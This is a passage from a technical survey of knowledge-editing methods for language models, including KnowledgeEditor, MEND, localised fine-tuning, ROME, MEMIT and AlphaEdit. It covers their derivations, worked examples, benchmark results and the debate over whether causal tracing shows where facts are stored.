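De Cao and colleagues moved the preparation out of the model. Their KnowledgeEditor is a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is a change to another network's weights. It takes the question, the old answer and the new answer as text, compresses them into one vector, and computes for each weight matrix

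$$\Delta W=s\,\big(A\odot\nabla_W L+B\big).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. $A$ rescales the fine-tuning gradient, $B$ adds a shift, and $s$, a number between 0 and 1, scales the whole update. $A$ and $B$ are each an outer product of two vectors, since a hypernetwork that produced every entry separately would be far too big.

The hypernetwork learns from example edits while the original model stays fixed. It is trained to make the new answer probable while keeping the KL divergence between the old and new predictions for other inputs below a cap. The cap starts loose and is tightened by a fifth whenever more than 90% of the edits succeed. This method constrains the model's outputs, whereas Zhu and colleagues constrained its weights. When De Cao and colleagues trained the same hypernetwork with a limit on weight changes instead, the question-answering model kept only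 46.66% of its other predictions, compared with 98.73% under the KL cap.

However, the new answer appeared slightly less often, in 94.65% of cases, because KnowledgeEditor makes one update and stops even if that update fails. Allowing it to repeat the update raised the figure to 99.23%. Including paraphrases in the training examples helped edits carry over to paraphrases. On fact-checking, the share of paraphrases that followed the edit rose from 82.69% to 95.25%.

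### How MEND transforms a gradient

Mitchell and colleagues also trained a separate editor rather than the model itself, but their editor, MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), takes the fine-tuning gradient as input. The gradient contains detailed information about which weights affect the answer, but its size is a problem. A square weight matrix with $d$ rows has $d^2$ entries, and $d$ is around 10,000 in the largest models they considered.

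For one token, the gradient is the outer product $\delta u^\top$, so it can be computed from the vectors $u$ and $\delta$, which together have only $2d$ entries. MEND passes these vectors through a small network $g$, which returns two vectors of the same sizes, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$. The edit is their outer product, $\tilde\delta\tilde u^\top$.

The parameter counts for a single matrix with $d=10{,}000$ show how much this saves. The second and fourth rows use low-rank maps, which reduce the input to $r$ numbers and compute the output from those. The value $r=100$ is an example.

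| Map from gradient to edit | Parameters | For $d=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole gradient in, two vectors out | $d^2\cdot 2d=2d^3$ | 2 trillion |
| The same, low-rank with $r=100$ | $r(d^2+2d)$ | about 10 billion |
| Two vectors in, two vectors out | $(2d)^2=4d^2$ | 400 million |
| Two low-rank layers as in MEND, $r=100$ | about $8dr$ | about 8 million |

The first of these editors would have about 180 times as many parameters as an 11-billion-parameter model. The second would need slightly more parameters than the matrix it edits, even with $r=1$.

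MEND's network joins $u$ and $\delta$ into one vector $z$ and applies two layers:

$$h=z+\sigma\big(s_1\odot(U_1V_1z+b)+o_1\big),\qquad g(z)=h+\sigma\big(s_2\odot U_2V_2h+o_2\big).$$

$U_1V_1$ and $U_2V_2$ are the low-rank maps, and $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. Weight matrices of the same shape share one such network, so a transformer whose MLP layers are all editable needs only two networks. The scales $s$ and offsets $o$ differ from layer to layer.

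Each of $g$'s two layers adds a correction to its input. Both corrections start at zero, so before training $g$ returns its input unchanged and MEND starts from the ordinary gradient. Mitchell and colleagues also rescale the inputs, because $u$ and $\delta$ can differ in size by several orders of magnitude. On a text-generation task with a small GPT model, the success rate dropped from 0.86 to 0.27 without the zero start and to 0.02 without the rescaling.

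Once MEND has been through training, an edit takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the edit prompt and new answer, and save the input $u$ to each editable matrix.
2. Compute $-\log p(y_e\mid x_e)$ and work backwards through the model to find $\delta$ for each matrix.
3. Pass each pair $(u,\delta)$ through $g$ to get $(\tilde u,\tilde\delta)$. There is one pair per token, and the network transforms each separately.
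4. Add up the outer products and subtract the result from the weights, $W\leftarrow W-\alpha\sum_i\tilde\delta_i\tilde u_i^\top$, with a step size $\alpha$ that MEND has learned for that layer.

The procedure has no loop. Step 4 sums over tokens, so the edit can have a higher rank than a single outer product. In KnowledgeEditor, the matrices $A$ and $B$ are each a single outer product, however long the answer is.

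To train $g$, Mitchell and colleagues draw an edit, a rephrasing of it $(x_e',y_e')$, and an unrelated input $x_{loc}$. They apply the edit as above to get weights $\tilde\theta$, and then minimise

$$L=c_{edit}L_e+L_{loc},$$

$$L_e=-\log p_{\tilde\theta}(y_e'\mid x_e'),\qquad L_{loc}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{loc})\,\|\,p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot\mid x_{loc})\big),$$

with $c_{edit}=0.1$ in all experiments. The two terms resemble those of Editable Training, with one important change. $L_e$ scores the answer to the rephrasing, so the editor has to learn edits that carry over to other wordings. There is no base-task term, because training updates only $g$ and never the model. For the same reason, nobody has to differentiate through a gradient step, which saves much of the memory that Editable Training needs.

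Mitchell and colleagues picked the unrelated inputs at random, so MEND is rarely trained on questions that resemble the edit but have a different answer. They suspect that this explains errors like the one about the Mexican vice president. In another example, they edited a model to answer that Opel makes the Astra. The model still correctly named Ford as the maker of the Mustang, but it named Opel as the maker of the F-150 and the Golf, both of which it had got right before the edit.

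### MEND on large models

Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with KnowledgeEditor and with two forms of fine-tuning. The first, plain fine-tuning, repeated the gradient step until the model gave the new answer. The second also had access to the training set and included a KL penalty on unrelated inputs. Edit success is the average accuracy on the edit prompt and its rephrasings, so it combines reliability and generality:

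| Editor | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | GPT-J, 6 billion | T5-XL, 2.8 billion | T5-XXL, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Editable Training is missing because it needed too much memory to run on any of these models. KnowledgeEditor ran but almost never made a successful edit, though it had scored 0.95 and 0.98 on the small models De Cao and colleagues designed it for. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that turning the text of a request directly into weight changes is too hard, and that two outer products can't hold enough information for a long answer.

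Mitchell and colleagues' results don't support their claim that MEND is the only approach that effectively edits models with more than 10 billion parameters. T5-XXL is the only model of that size in the comparison, and plain fine-tuning scored 0.87 on it, just behind MEND's 0.89. The two were also similar in locality, since accuracy on other questions fell by less than 0.001 after either kind of edit. That small drop may be weak evidence of locality, though, because Mitchell and colleagues note that the T5 models were perhaps not fully trained for question answering, so an edit could also give them useful training on the task.

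The case for MEND is much stronger on the other three models. On GPT-J, it had a higher success rate than fine-tuning and did about a quarter of the damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text. However, each edit to the two GPT models was meant to produce a particular ten-token continuation of a Wikipedia passage, not to change a fact. The "rephrasing" was the same passage with its beginning cut off.

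On small models, Editable Training scored 0.99 on both fact-checking and question answering, about the same as MEND, and 0.93 on text generation, where MEND scored 0.86. MEND's main contribution was to get similar results on models too large for Editable Training to fit in memory.

### Fine-tuning reconsidered

After MEND, papers on model editing usually included fine-tuning only as a weak baseline. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that it did badly because of how researchers implemented it. One common version, FT-L, limits weight changes as Zhu and colleagues did, but computes the loss only on the last token of the answer. A model cannot learn to write "Andy Burnham" from the last token alone, and in the 2025 paper's tests, almost all FT-L edits failed on most models. A later version, FT-M, trains on the whole answer.

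Their main objection is to the order in which existing code trained on many requests. It worked "depth-first", training on one request until the model had learned it, then moving on and never returning. Ordinary fine-tuning is "breadth-first", going through the whole set of requests several times. Each pass, or epoch, moves every answer a little closer to its target.

Yang and colleagues changed only the training order, from depth-first to breadth-first, when they used FT-M to make 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B. Reliability rose from 75.3% to 99.7% and generality from 67.2% to 91.8%. To find out why, they split the edits into five consecutive groups of 200. After depth-first training, the groups' success rates were 51%, 71%, 76%, 86% and 96%, in order, so later edits had been overwriting earlier ones. After breadth-first training, every group's success rate was at least 97%.

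The edited model was still worse at general tasks. Yang and colleagues reduced this loss by using mini-batches, which average the gradients of several requests before each step, and by choosing better weights to update. They tried 160 locations in Llama 3 8B, five in each of its 32 layers. Nearly all of them gave almost perfect reliability, which suggests that an editor can store a new fact almost anywhere in the network. The locations differed mainly in generality and in how well the model kept its other abilities. For Llama 3 8B they chose the matrix $W_{out}$ in layer 22. They call the method LocFT-BF, for localised fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline.

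They then compared it with newer editors on 3,000 edits. One of these, RLEdit, is a descendant of MEND that trains its hypernetwork by reinforcement learning. The models had to write out their answers without help, which is a stricter test than the usual one. "Capability" is an average score on five general benchmarks, including school mathematics and translation. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

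| Editor | Reliability, zsRE | Generality, zsRE | Capability, zsRE | Reliability, CounterFact | Generality, CounterFact | Capability, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.3 | – | – | 57.3 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 19.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 | 55.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.1 |

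LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, beating the runner-up by an average of 33.7 points. It was also more consistent. On Mistral 7B, for example, its reliability on zsRE was 98.9%, while AlphaEdit's was 3.3%. In the largest test, 100,000 zsRE edits to a model with 72 billion parameters, reliability was 99.8%, generality was 57.6%, and capability fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

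Choosing a single location matters for these results. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B on the CounterFact edits, generality was 95.1%, but capability fell to 31.5%.

LocFT-BF is least dependable on generality. On CounterFact, its generality was as low as 11.8% for one model, Qwen2.5 7B. This rose to 44.9% when LocFT-BF, like MEMIT and AlphaEdit, trained on each prompt with random text in front of it. Switching to a different fine-tuning library also raised its generality on CounterFact for Llama 3 8B from 33.2% to 71.5%, a difference as large as many of the gaps between methods. Yang and colleagues attribute this increase to low-level details such as how the loss averages over tokens.

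The comparison also favours LocFT-BF because it returns to all 3,000 requests in every epoch, while in a true sequence each edit has to survive the later ones without being trained on again. Yang and colleagues reply that requests rarely arrive strictly one at a time, and that an operator can add each new request to the accumulated list and fine-tune again. This is reasonable as long as the operator keeps the list. However, depth-first and breadth-first training are the same when there is only one request, so the problems that De Cao and colleagues found with fine-tuning on a single fact remain.

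A more serious gap is that Yang and colleagues replaced the usual locality test with the capability benchmarks, which they consider a more rigorous check for side effects. A model can still do well at mathematics after an edit but give wrong answers about neighbouring facts. *KLOD* reported locality for LocFT-BF after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, and the method scored 99.77% on reliability and 1.87% on locality.

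## Editing by solving for new weights in ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit depend on a theory of how the model stores facts, unlike fine-tuning and MEND, which start from a gradient. These three methods treat $W_{out}$ as a lookup from keys to values, compute the value that the subject's key should return, and then solve an equation for the new matrix. They require choosing beforehand which layer to edit and at which token to read the key.

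### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues made this choice for ROME with a method they call causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. Clean run: the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its hidden states.
2. Corrupted run: they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model loses much of its information about the subject and probably stops answering "Seattle".
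3. Restored run: they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer.

If putting back a state makes "Seattle" much more probable again, that state carried information the model needed for its answer. The size of this gain is the state's indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE}=P_{restored}(\text{Seattle})-P_{corrupted}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Meng and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL had learned. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Two groups of states had large effects. One was in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring one state in layer 15 of 48 raised the probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

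They then traced the MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs, compared with 1.6 points for attention. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome* points out that a test that restores ten layers can't identify a single layer that holds the fact.

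Another test supported the role of the MLP layers. Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state at the subject's last token but kept the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers mostly kept its effect. It seems that the middle MLP layers turn an encoding of the subject into facts about it, after which the later MLP layers matter much less.

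The averages hide some exceptions. When the model recalls where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, for example, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the middle MLP layers read the subject at its last token and add what the model has stored about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could hold any fact, so ROME edits just one, layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.

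### ROME in three steps

Suppose the request is to move the Space Needle to Paris. From here on, $W$ stands for $W_{out}$ in the chosen layer.

**Step 1: find the key.** The vector that enters $W$ at the last token of "Space Needle" varies with the words before it. ROME puts several short random texts $x_j$ in front of the subject $s$ and averages the results:

$$k_*=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N k(x_j+s).$$

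The averaging helps a little. Without the random texts, ROME's overall score on CounterFact was 86.1 instead of 89.2.

**Step 2: find the value.** ROME looks for a vector $z$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token. It uses gradient descent, but only on $z$, and the model's weights stay fixed:

$$v_*=\arg\min_z\ \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N-\log P_z(o^*\mid x_j+p)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big).$$

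Here $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place, $o^*$ is the new object, $p$ is the edit prompt, and $\beta$ weights the second term. That term keeps the model's continuation of a different prompt, $p'$ ("Space Needle is a"), close to the original one, to protect what Meng and colleagues call the subject's "essence". Without it, $z$ could make "Paris" probable by making the model treat the Space Needle as a perfume or a football club.

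This protection is imperfect. After ROME edited a model to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model wrote in one sample that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office".

**Step 3: insert the pair.** The new matrix $\hat W$ must return $v_*$ for $k_*$, while fitting the pairs already in the layer as well as possible. If the columns of $K$ are the stored keys and the columns of $V$ are their values, the problem is

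$$\min_{\hat W}\lVert\hat WK-V\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat Wk_*=v_*.$$

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made $W$ the best fit to the stored pairs, which means that $WKK^\top=VK^\top$. The constraint adds one term to this equation, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier):

$$\hat WKK^\top=VK^\top+\Lambda k_*^\top.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(\hat W-W)C=\Lambda k_*^\top$, where $C=KK^\top$. The constraint $\hat Wk_*=v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

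$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The change is an outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one, which explains the name Rank-One Model Editing.

The exact constraint makes the edit reliable, because multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives $Wk_*+(v_*-Wk_*)=v_*$. The key covariance matrix $C$ keeps the edit local. Among all the matrices that satisfy the constraint, the formula gives the one that changes the outputs for stored keys least, measured by total squared distance. Nobody has a list of a model's stored keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys that GPT produces when run on Wikipedia articles.

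A small example shows what $C$ does. Let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_*=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This $C$ could come from four stored copies of the key $(1,0)$ and one of the key $(0,1)$. The matrix currently returns $(1,1)$ for $k_*$, so the missing part is $v_*-Wk_*=(2,0)$. Next, $C^{-1}k_*=(0.25,1)$ and $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*=1.25$. The update is

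$$\frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.6\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output for $k_*$ moves by $0.4+1.6=2$, as required. The output moves by 0.4 for the common key $(1,0)$ and by 1.6 for the rare key $(0,1)$. If we ignore $C$ by replacing it with the identity matrix, both outputs move by 1. Over the five stored keys, the total squared movement is $4\times0.4^2+1.6^2=3.2$ with $C$ and 5 without it.

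ROME therefore puts most of the disturbance where the Wikipedia sample has few keys, so it protects facts about obscure subjects less than facts about common ones. Some later accounts, including *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), omit $C$ from the formula and then describe ROME as having no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts. The original formula does have one, because it includes $C$.

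The guarantee of reliability also covers only the output of one matrix for one averaged key, not the model's answer in a conversation. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, tested MEMIT, which averages its keys similarly. Edits succeeded 90.9% of the time when nothing preceded the prompt, but 72.7% of the time when the preceding sentence contained a rare word connected with the old object. For example, after an edit that makes Tim Cook an employee of Amazon, an earlier question about the iPhone can bring back the answer "Apple".

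### ROME's results on single edits

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning, KnowledgeEditor and MEND on GPT-2 XL, using 10,000 records from zsRE and 7,500 from CounterFact. Both kinds of fine-tuning changed a single MLP layer, and one of them also limited how far each weight could move. KnowledgeEditor and MEND each appear twice, first as originally trained on Wikipedia text and then after retraining on the dataset in question. All figures are percentages:

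| Editor | Reliability, zsRE | Generality, zsRE | Reliability, CounterFact | Generality, CounterFact | Locality, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 21.3 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 82.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with weight limit | 92.3 | 47.2 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 65.5 | 61.4 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| KnowledgeEditor, retrained | 92.4 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 |
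| MEND | 75.9 | 65.3 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND, retrained | 99.4 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME has no clear advantage on zsRE. Its reliability is only slightly higher than that of the other editors, retrained MEND scores 11 points higher on paraphrases, and locality scores on this dataset barely differ between editors.

On CounterFact, every editor except ROME either failed on many paraphrases or changed the answers for many neighbouring subjects, and some did both. Retraining made MEND and KnowledgeEditor much better on paraphrases but ruined their locality. For example, if retrained MEND edited a model to place one university in Glasgow instead of Ankara, the model would usually rate Glasgow as more probable than Ankara for neighbouring institutions too. ROME's locality was only 2.7 points below the unedited model's.

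The pattern was similar on GPT-J with 2,000 records. ROME scored 99.1% on generality and 78.9% on locality. Fine-tuning with a weight limit scored nearly as high on locality, at 78.6%, but only 47.9% on generality. Plain fine-tuning scored 96.6% on generality but only 10.3% on locality.

These CounterFact scores only measure which of two objects is more probable, so an edit can pass by a small margin. On paraphrases, ROME's edits made the new object more probable than the old one by an average of 62.7 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for MEND before retraining.

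One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After ROME made this edit, the model wrote that Curie was a physician who invented the first vaccine, and it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before. After KnowledgeEditor made the same edit, the model also placed Millikan in medicine, and some of its text about Curie broke down into repetitions of "medicine".

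Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from models with 50 different edits. The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to choose ROME's text over text from fine-tuning with a weight limit as more consistent with the new fact. However, they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a difference that did not show up in the automatic fluency score.

### MEMIT replaces the exact constraint with least squares

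ROME inserts one fact at a time, and repeated use eventually ruins the model. MEMIT was designed to insert thousands of facts in one update. Meng and colleagues put the new keys into a matrix $K$ and their intended values into $V$, with one column per fact. The stored pairs are now $K_0$ and $V_0$. Instead of requiring an exact match for the new pairs, MEMIT adds their error to the error on the old ones:

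$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert\hat WK_0-V_0\rVert^2+\lVert\hat WK-V\rVert^2.$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. With $\hat W=W+\Delta$, the best solution satisfies

$$(W+\Delta)(K_0K_0^\top+KK^\top)=V_0K_0^\top+VK^\top.$$

As before, $W$ already fits the stored pairs, so $WK_0K_0^\top=V_0K_0^\top$ and these terms cancel. That leaves

$$\Delta(K_0K_0^\top+KK^\top)=(V-WK)K^\top.$$

Writing $C_0$ for $K_0K_0^\top$ and $R$ for the missing part $V-WK$ gives MEMIT's update:

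$$\Delta=RK^\top(C_0+KK^\top)^{-1}.$$

Meng and colleagues again estimate the covariance from a sample of text. They multiply it by $\lambda$, typically 15,000, which sets how much weight old keys get relative to new ones.

Using this formula on the earlier example, with $C_0=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and the same single fact, gives

$$\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.22&0.89\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

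The output for $k_*$ is now about $(2.11,1)$, not the requested $(3,1)$. The common key moves by 0.22 and the rare key by 0.89, so both move less than they did with ROME. In fact, for a single fact, MEMIT's update is always ROME's update multiplied by

$$\frac{s}{1+s},\qquad s=k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*.$$

In the example, $s=1.25$ and the factor is $5/9$. The edit moves the output in the same direction but stops short of $v_*$, which favours locality over reliability. The edit can still succeed, because the new object may become the most probable answer before the output reaches $v_*$.

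In practice, the difference is often tiny. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) compared the two formulas on 1,000 single CounterFact edits, using a more stable version of ROME and restricting both methods to one layer. On GPT-2 XL, both scored 97.9% on generality, and locality was 75.3% for ROME and 75.2% for MEMIT. On Llama 2 7B, the difference was larger and in the direction the formulas suggest. MEMIT had lower generality than ROME (91.7% compared with 96.7%) and slightly higher locality (82.8% compared with 80.8%).

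Gupta and colleagues also showed that batches don't require least squares. Their editor EMMET keeps ROME's exact constraint for every fact in a batch:

$$\Delta=R\,(K^\top C_0^{-1}K)^{-1}K^\top C_0^{-1}.$$

This works only if the new keys are independent of each other, and inverting the inner matrix often causes large numerical errors. They therefore add a small multiple $\alpha$ of the identity matrix to it. The formula is then algebraically the same as MEMIT's with $C_0$ multiplied by $\alpha$, so the constraint is no longer exact. As this equivalence would suggest, they found that the two editors performed very similarly.

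### How MEMIT spreads a change over several layers

MEMIT's other innovation is to edit several layers. In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues use layers 3 to 8, where tracing found that the MLP layers had a large effect. A batch of edits takes four steps:

1. For each fact, use gradient descent to find a hidden state $z_i$ for the subject's last token at layer 8 that makes the model give the new object.
2. At layer 3, apply the formula above so that the layer contributes one sixth of the gap between $z_i$ and the current hidden state at layer 8.
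3. Run the model again to obtain new keys and measure what remains of the gap, since the change to layer 3 affects every later layer.
4. Repeat this for layers 4 to 8, aiming at one fifth, one quarter, one third, one half and finally all of the remaining gap.

In symbols, layer $l$ tries to add

$$r_i^l=\frac{z_i-h_i^L}{L-l+1},$$

where $L$ is the last edited layer and $h_i^L$ is the current hidden state there. If each layer contributed exactly its share, all six would contribute equally. Least squares makes them fall short, so later layers try to make up for earlier ones, but nothing makes up for a shortfall at layer 8. The reason for spreading the change is that smaller changes to each matrix tend to make an edit more robust.

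Gupta and colleagues stress that spreading edits across several layers is separate from the least-squares formula, and that earlier comparisons of ROME and MEMIT did not separate the two. Editing one layer was enough for batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. Spreading the edits helped with larger batches in those models, but not in Llama 2 7B.

### AlphaEdit's projection

MEMIT adds the errors on old and new facts together, so it can always reduce one at the expense of the other. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to remove this trade-off by allowing only changes that leave the stored keys alone. They look for a $\Delta$ with $\Delta K_0=0$, which would give

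$$(W+\Delta)K_0=WK_0=V_0.$$

Such a $\Delta$ acts only along directions in which every stored key has a zero component. To find these directions, Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, which are at right angles to each other. Each eigenvalue measures the size of the stored keys' components along its eigenvector. They collect the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero in a matrix $\hat U$ and form the projection $P=\hat U\hat U^\top$, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies along those eigenvectors. A weight change of the form $\Delta P$ therefore leaves the outputs for the stored keys unchanged.

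With these keys safe, the old error can leave the objective. AlphaEdit minimises

$$\lVert(W+\Delta P)K-V\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta P\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta PK_p\rVert^2,$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term keeps the change small, and the third protects the earlier edits. The solution closely resembles MEMIT's:

$$\Delta P=RK^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P+KK^\top P+I)^{-1}.$$

In the two-dimensional example, the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, so there is no unused direction and AlphaEdit's projection would prevent any change. Real models are in much the same position. Gupta and colleagues note that $C_0$ has an inverse once the sample contains as many independent keys as a key has entries. That number is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL, and the samples are far larger. ROME requires this inverse, but a matrix with an inverse has no zero eigenvalues, and so no unused directions for AlphaEdit to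 edit in.

Fang and colleagues deal with this in a footnote. Because eigenvalues are "rarely strictly zero", they treat every eigenvalue up to $10^{-2}$ as zero. The projection is therefore approximate, since it keeps directions that stored keys use very little rather than not at all.

Adding a third dimension to the example shows the effect. Let $C_0=\mathrm{diag}(4,1,0.001)$, $k_*=(1,1,1)$ and $v_*=(3,1,1)$, with $W$ again the identity matrix. $P$ keeps only the third direction, and AlphaEdit's update has first row $(0,0,1)$ and zeros elsewhere. The outputs for the keys $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ do not change, and the total squared change in the outputs for the stored keys is 0.001. The edit moves the output for $k_*$ only halfway to $v_*$, because AlphaEdit also penalizes large updates.

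AlphaEdit's guarantee is also limited to the keys it samples, which come from about 100,000 Wikipedia facts. For a fact outside the sample, an edit changes the output for its key whenever that key overlaps with the edited one in the directions that $P$ keeps. Suresh and Hariharan also point out that the guarantee depends on reading the key at the right place.

AlphaEdit protects neighbouring facts less well in practice than in theory. In Fang and colleagues' own test, which made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, locality fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% afterwards. Suresh and Hariharan obtained 69.0% when they repeated the test. AlphaEdit did considerably less damage than MEMIT, which scored 51.6%, but many neighbouring facts still changed. AlphaEdit's proof that preserved knowledge stays the same applies only to an idealised projection and to the sampled keys.

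### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues saw ROME partly as a test of their theory of how facts are stored. They applied it at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL and found that it worked best at the subject's last token and that generality peaked at layer 18. This matched the tracing results, and they concluded that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

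Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, objected that this comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing shows where each fact is, it should predict where to edit that fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many appeared to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could still change them.

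They then measured, for each fact, how strong the tracing effect was at a layer and how well an edit to that layer worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. They also tested how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain:

| Information used to predict edit success | Share of variation explained |
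|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing the individual fact adds almost nothing to predictions of how well an edit will work. One weakness of this result is that ROME's edits nearly always work, so there is little variation for tracing to explain. Their average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. However, tracing also added almost nothing when they scored edits on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, when they used MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, and when they edited GPT-2 XL.

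They also tried tasks that resemble tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact or making the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. Even on these tasks, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation.

ROME may work even if its rationale is wrong, because its formula does not require the old fact to be in the edited matrix. It needs a key that distinguishes the subject and a value that leads later layers to the new answer. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that, because each layer adds to the same hidden state, a change in one layer may override information that the model gathers in others. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so.

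*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a rank-one edit is roughly equivalent to changing a layer's activity along a single direction, which can alter the answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the component of that direction that normally has no influence on the output. They expect rank-one edits to exist in the MLP layers between the parts of a model that pass a fact along, whether or not those layers recall the fact.

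This reply defends ROME as an editor but removes one argument for the theory of storage, since a successful edit no longer shows where the fact was stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* found the same problem with a different behaviour, truthfulness, in a seven-billion-parameter model. The best changes to 16 randomly chosen attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) often worked as well as the best changes to 16 heads that appeared to encode truthfulness. Editing a single head was as effective as fine-tuning across the model for five of 24 heads chosen at random.

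Hase and colleagues acknowledge that tracing is still useful for choosing a token, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average. Tracing may also help rule out broad regions of a model. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied tracing and ROME to Mamba, a language model with no attention or MLP layers. Tracing again found strong effects in the middle layers at the subject's last token, and ROME worked over a wide range of early and middle layers. For two of the three matrices they edited, generality fell after about layer 43, close to where tracing showed that the subject's last token stopped mattering.

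Trial edits are a better guide than tracing each fact when choosing which layer of a new model to edit. The trials should include paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, because an edit at nearly any layer can pass a test that uses only the edit prompt.

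## Testing whether the edit took

A reliability score of 99% can mean that the model writes the new answer when asked for it, or only that the new answer has become more probable than the old one. Papers use at least four measures of reliability, some stricter than others, so two papers can report the same score for edits of very different quality.

### From probability comparison to a finished answer

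The most lenient measure is CounterFact's probability comparison. For $N$ edits with prompts $x_i$, new objects $o_i^*$ and old objects $o_i^c$, the reliability score is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbf 1\big[P(o_i^*\mid x_i)>P(o_i^c\mid x_i)\big],$$

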